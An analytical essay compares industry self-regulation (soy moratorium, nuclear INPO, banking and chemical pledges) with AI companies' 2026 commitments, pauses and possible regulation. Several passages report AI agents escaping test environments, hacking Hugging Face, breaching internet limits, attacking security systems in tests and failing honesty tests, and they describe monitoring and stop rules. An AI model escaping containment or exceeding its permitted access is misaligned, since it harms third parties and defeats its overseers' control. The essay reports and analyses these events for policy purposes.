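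In 2005 the association made independent certification compulsory for all members. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examines the effect on accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. It compares the change at members' facilities after 2005 with the change at similar facilities outside the programme. It remains uncertain whether certification made members safer or cleaner. Certifiers mainly check that a company has the right management system rather than measuring its emissions, and each company hires its own certifier. More generally, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) say economists disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work at all.

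### Soy

In April 2006 Greenpeace traced soy from newly cleared parts of the Amazon to chicken that McDonald's sold in Europe. McDonald's and other buyers pressed the traders who exported the soy, and that July the traders promised not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after that month. They later moved the cut-off to July 2008. The pledge was for two years at first, but the traders kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely.

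Compliance was unusually easy to check. Brazil's space agency already tracked forest clearing by satellite, and a working group of traders and environmental organisations compared its maps with pictures of soy fields. Traders then stopped buying from farms that had planted soy on newly cleared land. They bought most of the region's soy, so a farmer they excluded had few other customers.

Holly Gibbs and colleagues measured the results in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015). In the two years before the pledge, nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1%. In the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna that the pledge did not cover, 11% to 23% of new soy fields still replaced natural vegetation each year.

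The Brazilian government was also cracking down on illegal clearing in those years, which could have caused the fall in Amazon deforestation. In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020), Robert Heilmayr and colleagues separated the effects of the moratorium and the crackdown by comparing deforestation before and after 2006, on land suitable and unsuitable for soy, and in the Amazon and the Cerrado.

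effect = (change on Amazon soy land − change on other Amazon land) − (change on Cerrado soy land − change on other Cerrado land)

The first bracket removes the effect of anything that applied to the whole Amazon, such as stricter policing. Subtracting the second removes the effect of anything that applied to soy land everywhere, such as a fall in the price of soy. The remaining effect was a reduction in clearing of 18,000 square kilometres over ten years, an area about the size of Kuwait, with a margin of error of 9,000 square kilometres. This estimate would be too high if the pledge pushed soy farmers into the Cerrado, because extra clearing there would make the Amazon look better by comparison.

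The pledge applied only to the field where the soy grew, not to the whole farm, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle and still sell soy from older fields. Gibbs and colleagues found illegal forest clearing on more than 600 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso, but the traders had excluded only 115 farms.

Most of the cost fell on farmers, who had not made the promise. Brazilian law lets a farmer in the Amazon clear up to 20% of a property, but the traders refused soy even from land cleared legally. The largest soy farmers' lobby, Aprosoja, started a competition investigation in December 2024 (Mongabay, *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now*, 2025). In August 2025 officials at the competition authority, CADE, gave the traders ten days to leave the pact or face fines of R$250,000 a day (All About Feed, *Brazil soy pact overturned*). A court suspended that order within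 days. On 30 September CADE's tribunal let the pact continue until the end of the year (Bloomberg, *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025*, 2025).

Mato Grosso, Brazil's biggest farming state, had meanwhile passed a law withdrawing tax incentives from companies that signed the pact. The Supreme Court allowed the law in April 2025 (Reuters' *Brazil's Supreme Court deals blow to Amazon 'Soy Moratorium'*, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. On 5 January the traders' association, whose members include Bunge and Cargill, announced its withdrawal, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). A judge had already frozen the competition case, so the timing suggests that the loss of tax breaks prompted the withdrawal.

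The Supreme Court ruled in August 2026 that the pact was constitutional and ordered an end to the cases against it, but it also upheld the state laws that punished companies for joining. By then every trader had left (The Brazilian Report, *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left*). The association welcomed the ruling but spoke of the pact in the past tense (Associated Press, 2026). In a letter to *Science*, de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026) called for the pact to be revived.

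### Banking

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme. Members promised to bring the emissions caused by their loans and investments to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Each bank chose its own targets and reported its own progress. The alliance's strongest penalty was to remove a bank from its list.

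The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied bank lending in 19 European countries in *Business as Usual* (2024). As in the chemical industry, the banks most exposed to polluting industries were more likely to make climate commitments. Banks that made commitments lent less to the sectors they had targeted, but so did banks that made none. Borrowers from the committed banks were no more likely to set climate targets. The commitments did improve the banks' ratings for environmental responsibility.

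Banks began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Republican politicians had claimed that membership broke competition law, and banks feared lawsuits, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025). The six largest American banks had all left by January 2025, and Canadian and then European banks followed. In April the alliance gave its members more flexibility over their targets, Argus Media reported in *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). Banks kept leaving, and on 3 October the remaining members voted to close the alliance.

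A bank can leave an alliance without changing its own plans, and Singapore's three large banks said they would continue with theirs. The campaign group Sierra Club reported in *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* that Wells Fargo had abandoned its goals but that the other five big American banks still had theirs, which the group considered too weak. Membership had made little measurable difference to lending, so leaving may not make much difference either.

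### Nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 in response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO still works alongside the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

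About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other companies, who know where a plant is likely to cut corners. The inspectors give each plant a grade, which INPO shares with the chief executives of the other companies at a private meeting. The public does not see the inspection reports. Some members resisted INPO's authority in its first five years, according to slides from CSIS, a think tank, and the industry responded by strengthening that authority.

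A bad INPO grade can cost a company money. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the reasons the system works (Ellis), and the blogger Devanney says a plant outside INPO would struggle to get insurance at all. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, an accident at any plant can oblige every operator to pay more than $150 million for each of its own reactors, so each company has a direct financial interest in how the others train their staff.

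The political scientist Joseph Rees named his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this shared fate, and judged INPO's self-regulation a surprising success. He called the federal regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In 1987 the regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the board of the plant's owner, and the owner's two top executives soon left.

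American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, largely because they broke down less and spent less time under repair. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders to compare with members as there were in the chemical industry, and the regulator tightened its rules over the same years. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

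### What lasted and what worked

| Pledge | Cost of compliance | Monitoring | Sanction | Threat of law | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1954 and 1964 | Potentially the core business | Research under company control; an administrator for advertising | Small fines on paper; court orders decades later | Strong in 1964 | Both promises stood for decades; the companies did not honour them |
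| Responsible Care | Moderate, and largely up to each member | Self-assessment, then certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Moderate after Bhopal | 37 years so far |
| Soy Moratorium | Low for traders, higher for farmers | Satellites and audits | Loss of buyers, for farmers | Weak at first; later laws punished members | 19 years |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Low in practice | Members' own reports | Removal from a list | Lawsuits threatened members for belonging | 4 years |
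| INPO | High, though a shutdown costs more | Inspectors from INPO and other plants | Higher insurance costs, pressure from peers, referral to the regulator | Strong and constant | 47 years so far |

How long a pledge lasts is a poor guide to whether it worked. Responsible Care has outlasted the Soy Moratorium by 18 years, probably in part because it required so little of its members. The Soy Moratorium and INPO changed behaviour most. Both relied on evidence that the people under inspection did not produce themselves, and both could impose a serious financial loss. Andrew King reached a similar view of self-regulation in general in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, naming outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

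Government attitudes best distinguish the pledges that lasted from those that ended. Lawmakers and regulators supported INPO and tolerated Responsible Care, while politicians made membership expensive for soy traders and banks. The prisoner's dilemma predicts that members will break a joint pledge to get ahead of one another, but the soy and banking pledges did not end that way. AI companies that agree to slow down together could likewise all keep the agreement and still have to abandon it because of competition law.

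INPO is the most encouraging model for AI companies, but they would find it hard to copy. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a company that shared its safety methods did not lose customers to the others. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Oil companies faced a similar difficulty in 2010, when the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, so although an accident at one might damage the reputation of all, the others would not have to help pay for it.

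Five cases cannot establish which of these features matters. Even if each of the table's four explanatory columns had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. INPO had strong monitoring, strong sanctions and a strong regulator all at once, so its history can't show whether it would have worked without one of them. The cases are also well known because they succeeded or failed conspicuously. Companies may have quietly kept or dropped many small promises that nobody has studied.

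None of the companies in these cases gave up its main business for the public's sake. Soy traders could buy from older fields, banks could lend to other customers, and utilities went on selling electricity. Only the tobacco companies made a promise that could have ruined them if they had kept it honestly. An AI company that delays a training run by six weeks is in much the same position as the soy traders, but one that promised to stop for years would be closer to the tobacco companies.

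## What AI companies have promised and done

Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies mostly promised to test their models, publish information and pay for safety research. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work, usually for a matter of weeks.

### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

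No developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and Musk launched xAI in July, before the letter's six-month period was over. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have met the letter's main request only because of its schedule. Nobody could have distinguished this from a deliberate pause, since the letter did not specify how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4 or who would check. The biologists of 1974 gave up experiments of their own, but most of the letter's signatories had no large training run to cancel, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

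In 2026, Amodei objected to the idea of a 2023 pause, arguing that the models of the time were too incoherent for researchers to learn much from them. This objection is reasonable for alignment research but less convincing for safety rules. Some of the rules OpenAI wrote in August 2026, such as isolating untrusted code from the internet, did not depend on studying a deceptive model, so a company could have written them in 2023.

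### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, none of which required them to slow AI development. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Nine more companies had made the same commitments by July 2024.

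Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the commitments into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

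A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it would score the same as one that did nothing. Some secrecy about security is sensible. But the low scores have been harder to attribute to secrecy since November 2026, when Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym. Anthropic had promised to invest in that security more than three years earlier, though companies now need stronger security than they did then because their models have become more worth stealing.

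In May 2024, 16 companies made commitments at an AI summit in Seoul that came closer to a pledge to pause. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below that level. Several other companies signed later.

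METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China had signed the Seoul pledge but were not among them. Others complied late. xAI produced a draft in time for the Paris summit, but it covered only future models. The company missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished version and published one in August. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and did not publish a full safety report until weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

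Publishing a document was the easier part of the promise, which could also require a company to abandon a model. No company is known to have abandoned a model on those grounds, and in February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to pause unilaterally.

### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made the most specific of the early promises. In July 2023 it set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control superintelligent AI. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

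The last two words limit the promise to the computers OpenAI had in 2023. If the company had 100 units of computing capacity that year and tripled it every year, it would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over four years, or 4,000 in all. Giving the team 20 units in each of those years would total 80, or 2% of the 4,000.

The team apparently did not get even the smaller amount. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and had never come close to providing 20%. OpenAI had published no timetable for handing over the computing power and outsiders could not inspect how the company divided it, so the public found out about the shortfall through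 the resignations.

### OpenAI's summer pause

After its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

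A second trigger followed on 7 August. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model that it had not yet released and that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required OpenAI to slow down in this situation.

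OpenAI's pause had the best trigger of any in 2026. The company had published the Critical level before it had a model near it, and it acted on a suspicion that it later confirmed, by 1 September. The framework's 2025 edition called for halting a Critical model's development until the company had specified safeguards to match. OpenAI wrote those safeguards itself within weeks and continued any work that already met them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic at that point as slowing some work, and added, "But neither is stopping".

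OpenAI said that the new safeguards had brought great cost and delay, but the only figure it gave was for its new monitors, which need computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If a fixed number of chips has to run both the models and the monitors, the models get 1/1.2 of them, or 83%, so their work slows down by about a sixth. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported expert estimates that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million of computing power investigating the hack. That is a trivial amount for a company of its size. The monitoring is a larger and more lasting sacrifice, and it is better evidence of sincerity, since a company that only wanted good publicity could have announced a pause and skipped the monitors. However, outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the monitors are running.

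OpenAI's monitoring rules also contain a small pause clause. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. If a likely breach of a critical security boundary caused the alert, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, but the rule makes stopping the default. OpenAI had no rule this clear for its pauses of whole training runs.

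In August Mia Glaese, OpenAI's safety lead, said that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026). On 28 August, ten days after announcing that its largest run was on hold, OpenAI restarted a large run. The company says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it did so once its new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI had written those requirements and judged for itself that it had met them, and it names no outside body that approved the restart. It had promised that government agencies and safety organisations would test Astra, but those tests were to cover what the model could do, not whether the training environment was secure.

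OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the restart and less than four weeks after the first warning about its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The release did not depend on the restarted run, because that run was for later versions of Astra.

OpenAI published more evidence to support releasing Astra than to support resuming training. One test checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. It used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that OpenAI's agents had been running when they attacked Hugging Face. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were removed, while Astra never attempted one.

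That is a large improvement, but a model that passes every test can still fail later. If a model fails none of n tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 tests without a failure, the true rate could therefore be about 3%, and a widely used agent attempts far more than 100 tasks. The next failure also involved the model's containment, whereas the tests covered its behaviour.

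### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any tool use by them, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The public learned of the wider pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed a different set of incidents involving federal websites. OpenAI's incident report identifies the escape of 20 September as the trigger for the wider pause, which had seemed uncertain because of that timing.

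In the statement quoted by Condon, OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. In its incident report, it committed to confirming that it had closed the gap and doing further adversarial testing before resuming. The second condition is firmer because an engineer can test whether a particular gap is closed.

The condition was still narrow. OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its network controls, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that those upgrades had proved insufficient. Repairing the latest gap reveals little about gaps nobody has found. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

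It is harder to tell when the September pause ended than when it began. By 17 November Epoch AI was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's newest public model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The pause covered evaluation, and OpenAI could hardly have prepared that model for release without evaluating it, so at least part of the pause must have ended within eight weeks. No outside body is known to have confirmed that OpenAI had met its conditions. People who have to infer a restart from a company's next product cannot judge whether the company restarted too soon.

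On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Beaumont described the release as delayed, but *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI had called off the October launch after the model failed tests that included honesty. The accounts are compatible if OpenAI dropped the October date and put its improvements into a later version, and GPT-6.2 did appear within two months.

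This is the hardest of OpenAI's measures to dismiss as a gap in the schedule, because the model existed and the company planned to start selling it in a particular month. However, OpenAI set the bar itself, and "didn't quite" sounds more like a judgement than a fixed score. The news also came a day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, though The Wall Street Journal reported it first. A company that withholds a model from customers can normally still use it internally, but in this case the September pause also restricted internal use while it lasted.

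### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no accident had prompted it. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time.

Because no accident prompted it, the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions. OpenAI stopped when continuing would have looked reckless, so its pauses reveal little about what it would do if nobody knew of the danger. But without an accident, outsiders have less to check. Only Anthropic knows how high its new standard is and how far short of it the company fell. It announced the delay on 30 November, when some of the six weeks had probably already passed.

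Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be almost half its lead. But six weeks is almost nothing compared with the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are needed to make the risk very small. Both judgements could be right, because Anthropic might lose much of its commercial lead while the industry as a whole slowed down very little.

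Even the commercial loss may be smaller than it appears. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. Anthropic could therefore wait six weeks and still be in roughly the same position relative to its main rival. RogerDearnaley also counted other sacrifices, including moving researchers from improving models to making them safe. That move is easier to verify than a delay, because an evaluator inside the company can ask people what they are working on.

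Anthropic says the delay helped it fix more than 18,000 security issues, but the significance of that number is hard to judge. If it did all of that work in November, it fixed at least 600 issues a day. Software presumably found most of them, and many must have been minor. A count of serious flaws, or of attacks that no longer work, would be more informative.

Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, and Rojas both reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, so the statement appears to be correct. But the pause was very new. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, so the pause can have lasted at most three weeks by the end of the month. A gap of that length between frontier models is not unusual. The pause would become a real sacrifice once Anthropic had a finished model that it could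 otherwise sell. It may already have one, since it had put off full internal use of a frontier model.

Amodei said that the 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier might become longer, and argued that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. The wait he wants the law to require is roughly four to six times as long, and Reuters saw the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic.

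How much delay the new rule adds depends on how long Anthropic waited before. A careful company would test a new model for some days anyway before letting researchers rely on it. If Anthropic waited ten days with earlier models, the rule adds only four. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the dates when its last few models finished training and when capabilities researchers first used them. It also decides which models advance the frontier, so it could exempt a model by classing it as a minor update.

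| Measure | Terms | Cost | Outside check | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | No reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; a large run on hold until 28 August | Weeks of delay; monitoring overhead of about 20% | None known for the restart | OpenAI judged that it had met its own new requirements |
| OpenAI, September | No training, evaluation or tool use for its most capable models | Not disclosed | None known for the restart | Gap closed and further testing done, in OpenAI's judgement; at least partly over by mid-November |
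| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | No launch in October | A planned product launch | Anyone could see that it was not on sale | GPT-6.2 Astra available by mid-November |
| Anthropic, general release | No new frontier models until it has better classifiers | Little by the end of November | Anyone can see a release | Anthropic decides |
| Anthropic, pretraining | At least six weeks, until January | Perhaps half of a three-month lead, less if rivals are also delayed | Embedded evaluators could check the start date | Anthropic decides in January |
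| Anthropic, 14-day wait | No capabilities research with a new frontier model | Up to two weeks for each model | Embedded evaluators could check the dates | Automatic |

The 14-day wait is the only one of these measures that ends without the company having to make a judgement. That makes it the easiest to check, but it also means Anthropic could resume on the fifteenth day however badly the model had behaved.

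### Other explanations for the pauses

Some sceptics suspect that OpenAI was short of chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. At the time, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing training, since it can use some of the freed chips to serve customers.

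The shortage may well have made the September pause easier. It does not explain the summer pause, because OpenAI began that pause before Astra was on sale and followed it by adding monitors that use more computing power. It also does not explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, unless the new model needed more chips to run than the old one.

The suspicion about Anthropic is that it announced the delay to raise its share price. The Straits Times reported that its shares fell below their initial price of $83 in the week before Amodei's essay, then rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day it appeared. But that rise implies a previous close of about $91.50, so the shares had recovered to well above $83 before the essay appeared. Announcing that the next product will be late is also an unusual way to attract investors. The rise does suggest that investors did not regard the delay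 as a serious loss, which is a reason to discount Amodei's description of it as very substantial.

The delay can also be read as political. Heather A. Cam, also commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress takes its seats, and feared a "fake out". Lotz likewise expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon. The announcement came after the November elections, so it could not have swayed voters, but Anthropic would like new legislators to think well of it. Amodei is open about the connection, calling the company's measures "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning the principles he wants in law. A political motive does not make the delay a sham, but the delay would look worse if Anthropic resumed in January without showing what it had improved.

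Amodei acknowledges that critics have also accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. The charge of capture does not fit the delay very well, because Anthropic slowed itself while its rivals remained free to continue. It fits the 14-day wait somewhat better, since a company that already observes a short wait can adapt more easily to a longer one. But a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would probably burden the company with the best internal models most, and in November that may have been Anthropic.

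It is more natural to accuse OpenAI of hype, because calling a model's hacking ability critical also advertises the model. That may be an incentive to announce such findings, but it cannot explain the whole episode. OpenAI also had to admit that its agents had attacked another company and that its fixes had failed, and US regulators then subpoenaed it over safety incidents.

Finally, a genuine pause now may be a poor guide to later conduct. Afterimage, another commenter on the same post, did not expect Anthropic to fake a pause in 2026, because it would lose people's trust for very little gain. Afterimage made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain could be enormous. If that is right, keeping a six-week promise is good evidence that Anthropic will keep the next one of that size, but weak evidence that it would genuinely pause when stopping would matter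 most.

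## Self-imposed limits compared with regulation

Regulation has two advantages over a voluntary pledge, though both are smaller than they first appear. A law would still bind a company that abandoned its pledge in the last months before superintelligence, if legislators had passed one by then and officials were willing to enforce it. Legislators also have a better claim than a company to decide how much risk the public must bear.

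### Who can undo a limit

| Limit | Who can undo it | How fast | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's pledge | Its executives or board | A day | Criticism, and perhaps some staff |
| An executive order | The president | A day | Very little after a change of party |
| A US state law | The state's legislature and governor, or Congress by overriding it | Months or years | Public votes |
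| A US federal law | Both houses of Congress and the president | Usually years | Public votes after long negotiation |
| An EU regulation | The European Parliament and the member states, on a proposal from the Commission | Months or years | Public votes in two bodies |

A law is hard to undo mainly because many people must agree to repeal it. Most bills in the US Senate, including repeals, need 60 of the 100 votes to reach a final vote. The debate is public, so people the law protects have time to object. Companies may also come to want a law once they have adjusted to it, as Biogen did with the DNA rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

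A law can also cover every developer at once. Amodei argues that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Suppose six companies make the same pledge and each has a 90% chance of keeping it, whatever the others do. The chance that all six keep it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If legal penalties raised each company's chance to 99%, the chance that all six complied would be about 94%.

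Governments also abandon limits. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The order had lasted less than 15 months, about half as long as Anthropic's promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. But executive orders are much easier to undo than most laws, because a new president can cancel them.

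The EU AI Act is harder to change than a company's own limits, but parts of it have been delayed. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The new dates were December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. The duties on developers of general-purpose models stayed in force. The Parliament and the member states had to agree to the delay, so everyone had months of warning, whereas Google dropped its list of forbidden AI applications in a day.

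Officials can also suspend a law without repealing it. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of the app's American business by 19 January 2025 or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, then kept extending the reprieve until a deal closed a year later. A legal limit on the pace of AI development could fail in the same way if it depended on a president who was reluctant to enforce it.

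The best case for pledges is that they can start sooner than laws and do not depend on elections. Microsoft's refusal to sell face recognition to US police departments has outlasted two changes of president. OpenAI wrote new security rules within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, while Congress passed nothing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei expected AI to change beyond recognition in the several years that Congress can take to act. A pledge can apply in the meantime, but a company can also drop it quickly, whereas the obstacles that make a law slow to pass also make it slow to repeal.

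### Self-regulation under the threat of law

Companies often restrain themselves because they fear stricter regulation. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to spend money and effort campaigning for a law.

A simplified version shows how the bargain works. Let W be what the public would gain from a law, S what it gains from the companies' own restraint, and K the cost of the campaign. The public campaigns only if the extra gain from a law exceeds that cost:

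W − S > K

Companies can therefore prevent the law by offering restraint worth W − K to the public, where W is the law's value to the public and K is what the public would spend campaigning for it. If W is 10 and K is 4, they must offer 6. The public loses nothing by accepting, because the law would also have left it with 6 after the campaign. The companies avoid stricter rules and the expense of lobbying, so both sides can benefit. This is a serious argument for self-regulation, and it holds even if companies act only in their own interest.

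By the same arithmetic, companies need to offer little when the public is badly organised. If the campaign would cost 7, restraint worth 3 is enough, and if it would cost 10 or more, the companies can offer nothing. In support of this, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that companies reduced their toxic releases more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Such groups also embarrass polluters directly, so fear of legislation may not explain the whole difference.

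The theory fits frontier AI imperfectly. It assumes that companies keep their word after the public campaign ends, but they could weaken the pledge later, and the public would have to organize a second campaign. People in other countries bear much of the risk but can't campaign effectively in Washington. Anthropic is also asking for a law while making its own pledges, which a company trying only to prevent legislation would not do. It may prefer a law because its pledges don't bind its rivals.

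In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite asked how a regulator should use such a threat. They pictured its options as a pyramid. At the wide base, the regulator persuades companies to comply, and most cases end there. If persuasion fails, it moves up through warnings and fines to criminal charges, and finally revokes the company's licence to operate. Persuasion works because companies know the regulator can impose these harsher penalties. Punishing every lapse provokes resistance and exhausts inspectors, but some companies will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades.

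Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed *enforced self-regulation*. Each company writes rules suited to its own business, and once a regulator approves them, breaking them is an offence. California's SB 53 is similar but has no approval stage. Ayres and Braithwaite would also give public interest groups the regulator's information and a seat in the negotiations, to stop regulators and companies from becoming too friendly.

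The US government can persuade AI companies, and it can hurt them badly, as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic showed, but it has few penalties in between for unsafe development. Escalating from persuasion to harsher penalties also works best when companies commit small breaches first and the regulator can respond before a large one. With a system capable of escaping control, the first serious breach might cause the harm that regulation was meant to prevent, so a regulator would need the power to stop work at an early sign of danger.

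### Participation, procedure and results

Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). A decision can be legitimate because the people it affects took part in making it, or because it solves their problems. Vivien Schmidt added a third in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), the quality of the procedure, including whether it is open and whether anyone has to answer for the outcome.

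| | A company that pauses | A company that resumes | A legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation: did the people affected have a say? | No | No | Its own voters did, through elections |
| Procedure: was the decision open to challenge? | Hardly; the company explains itself afterwards | Hardly; outsiders may have to infer the restart from the next product | Yes, in hearings, public votes and courts |
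| Results: what do people get? | Less risk for a time, and later benefits | Earlier benefits, and renewed risk | Lasting protection if the law is good; cost and delay if it is not |

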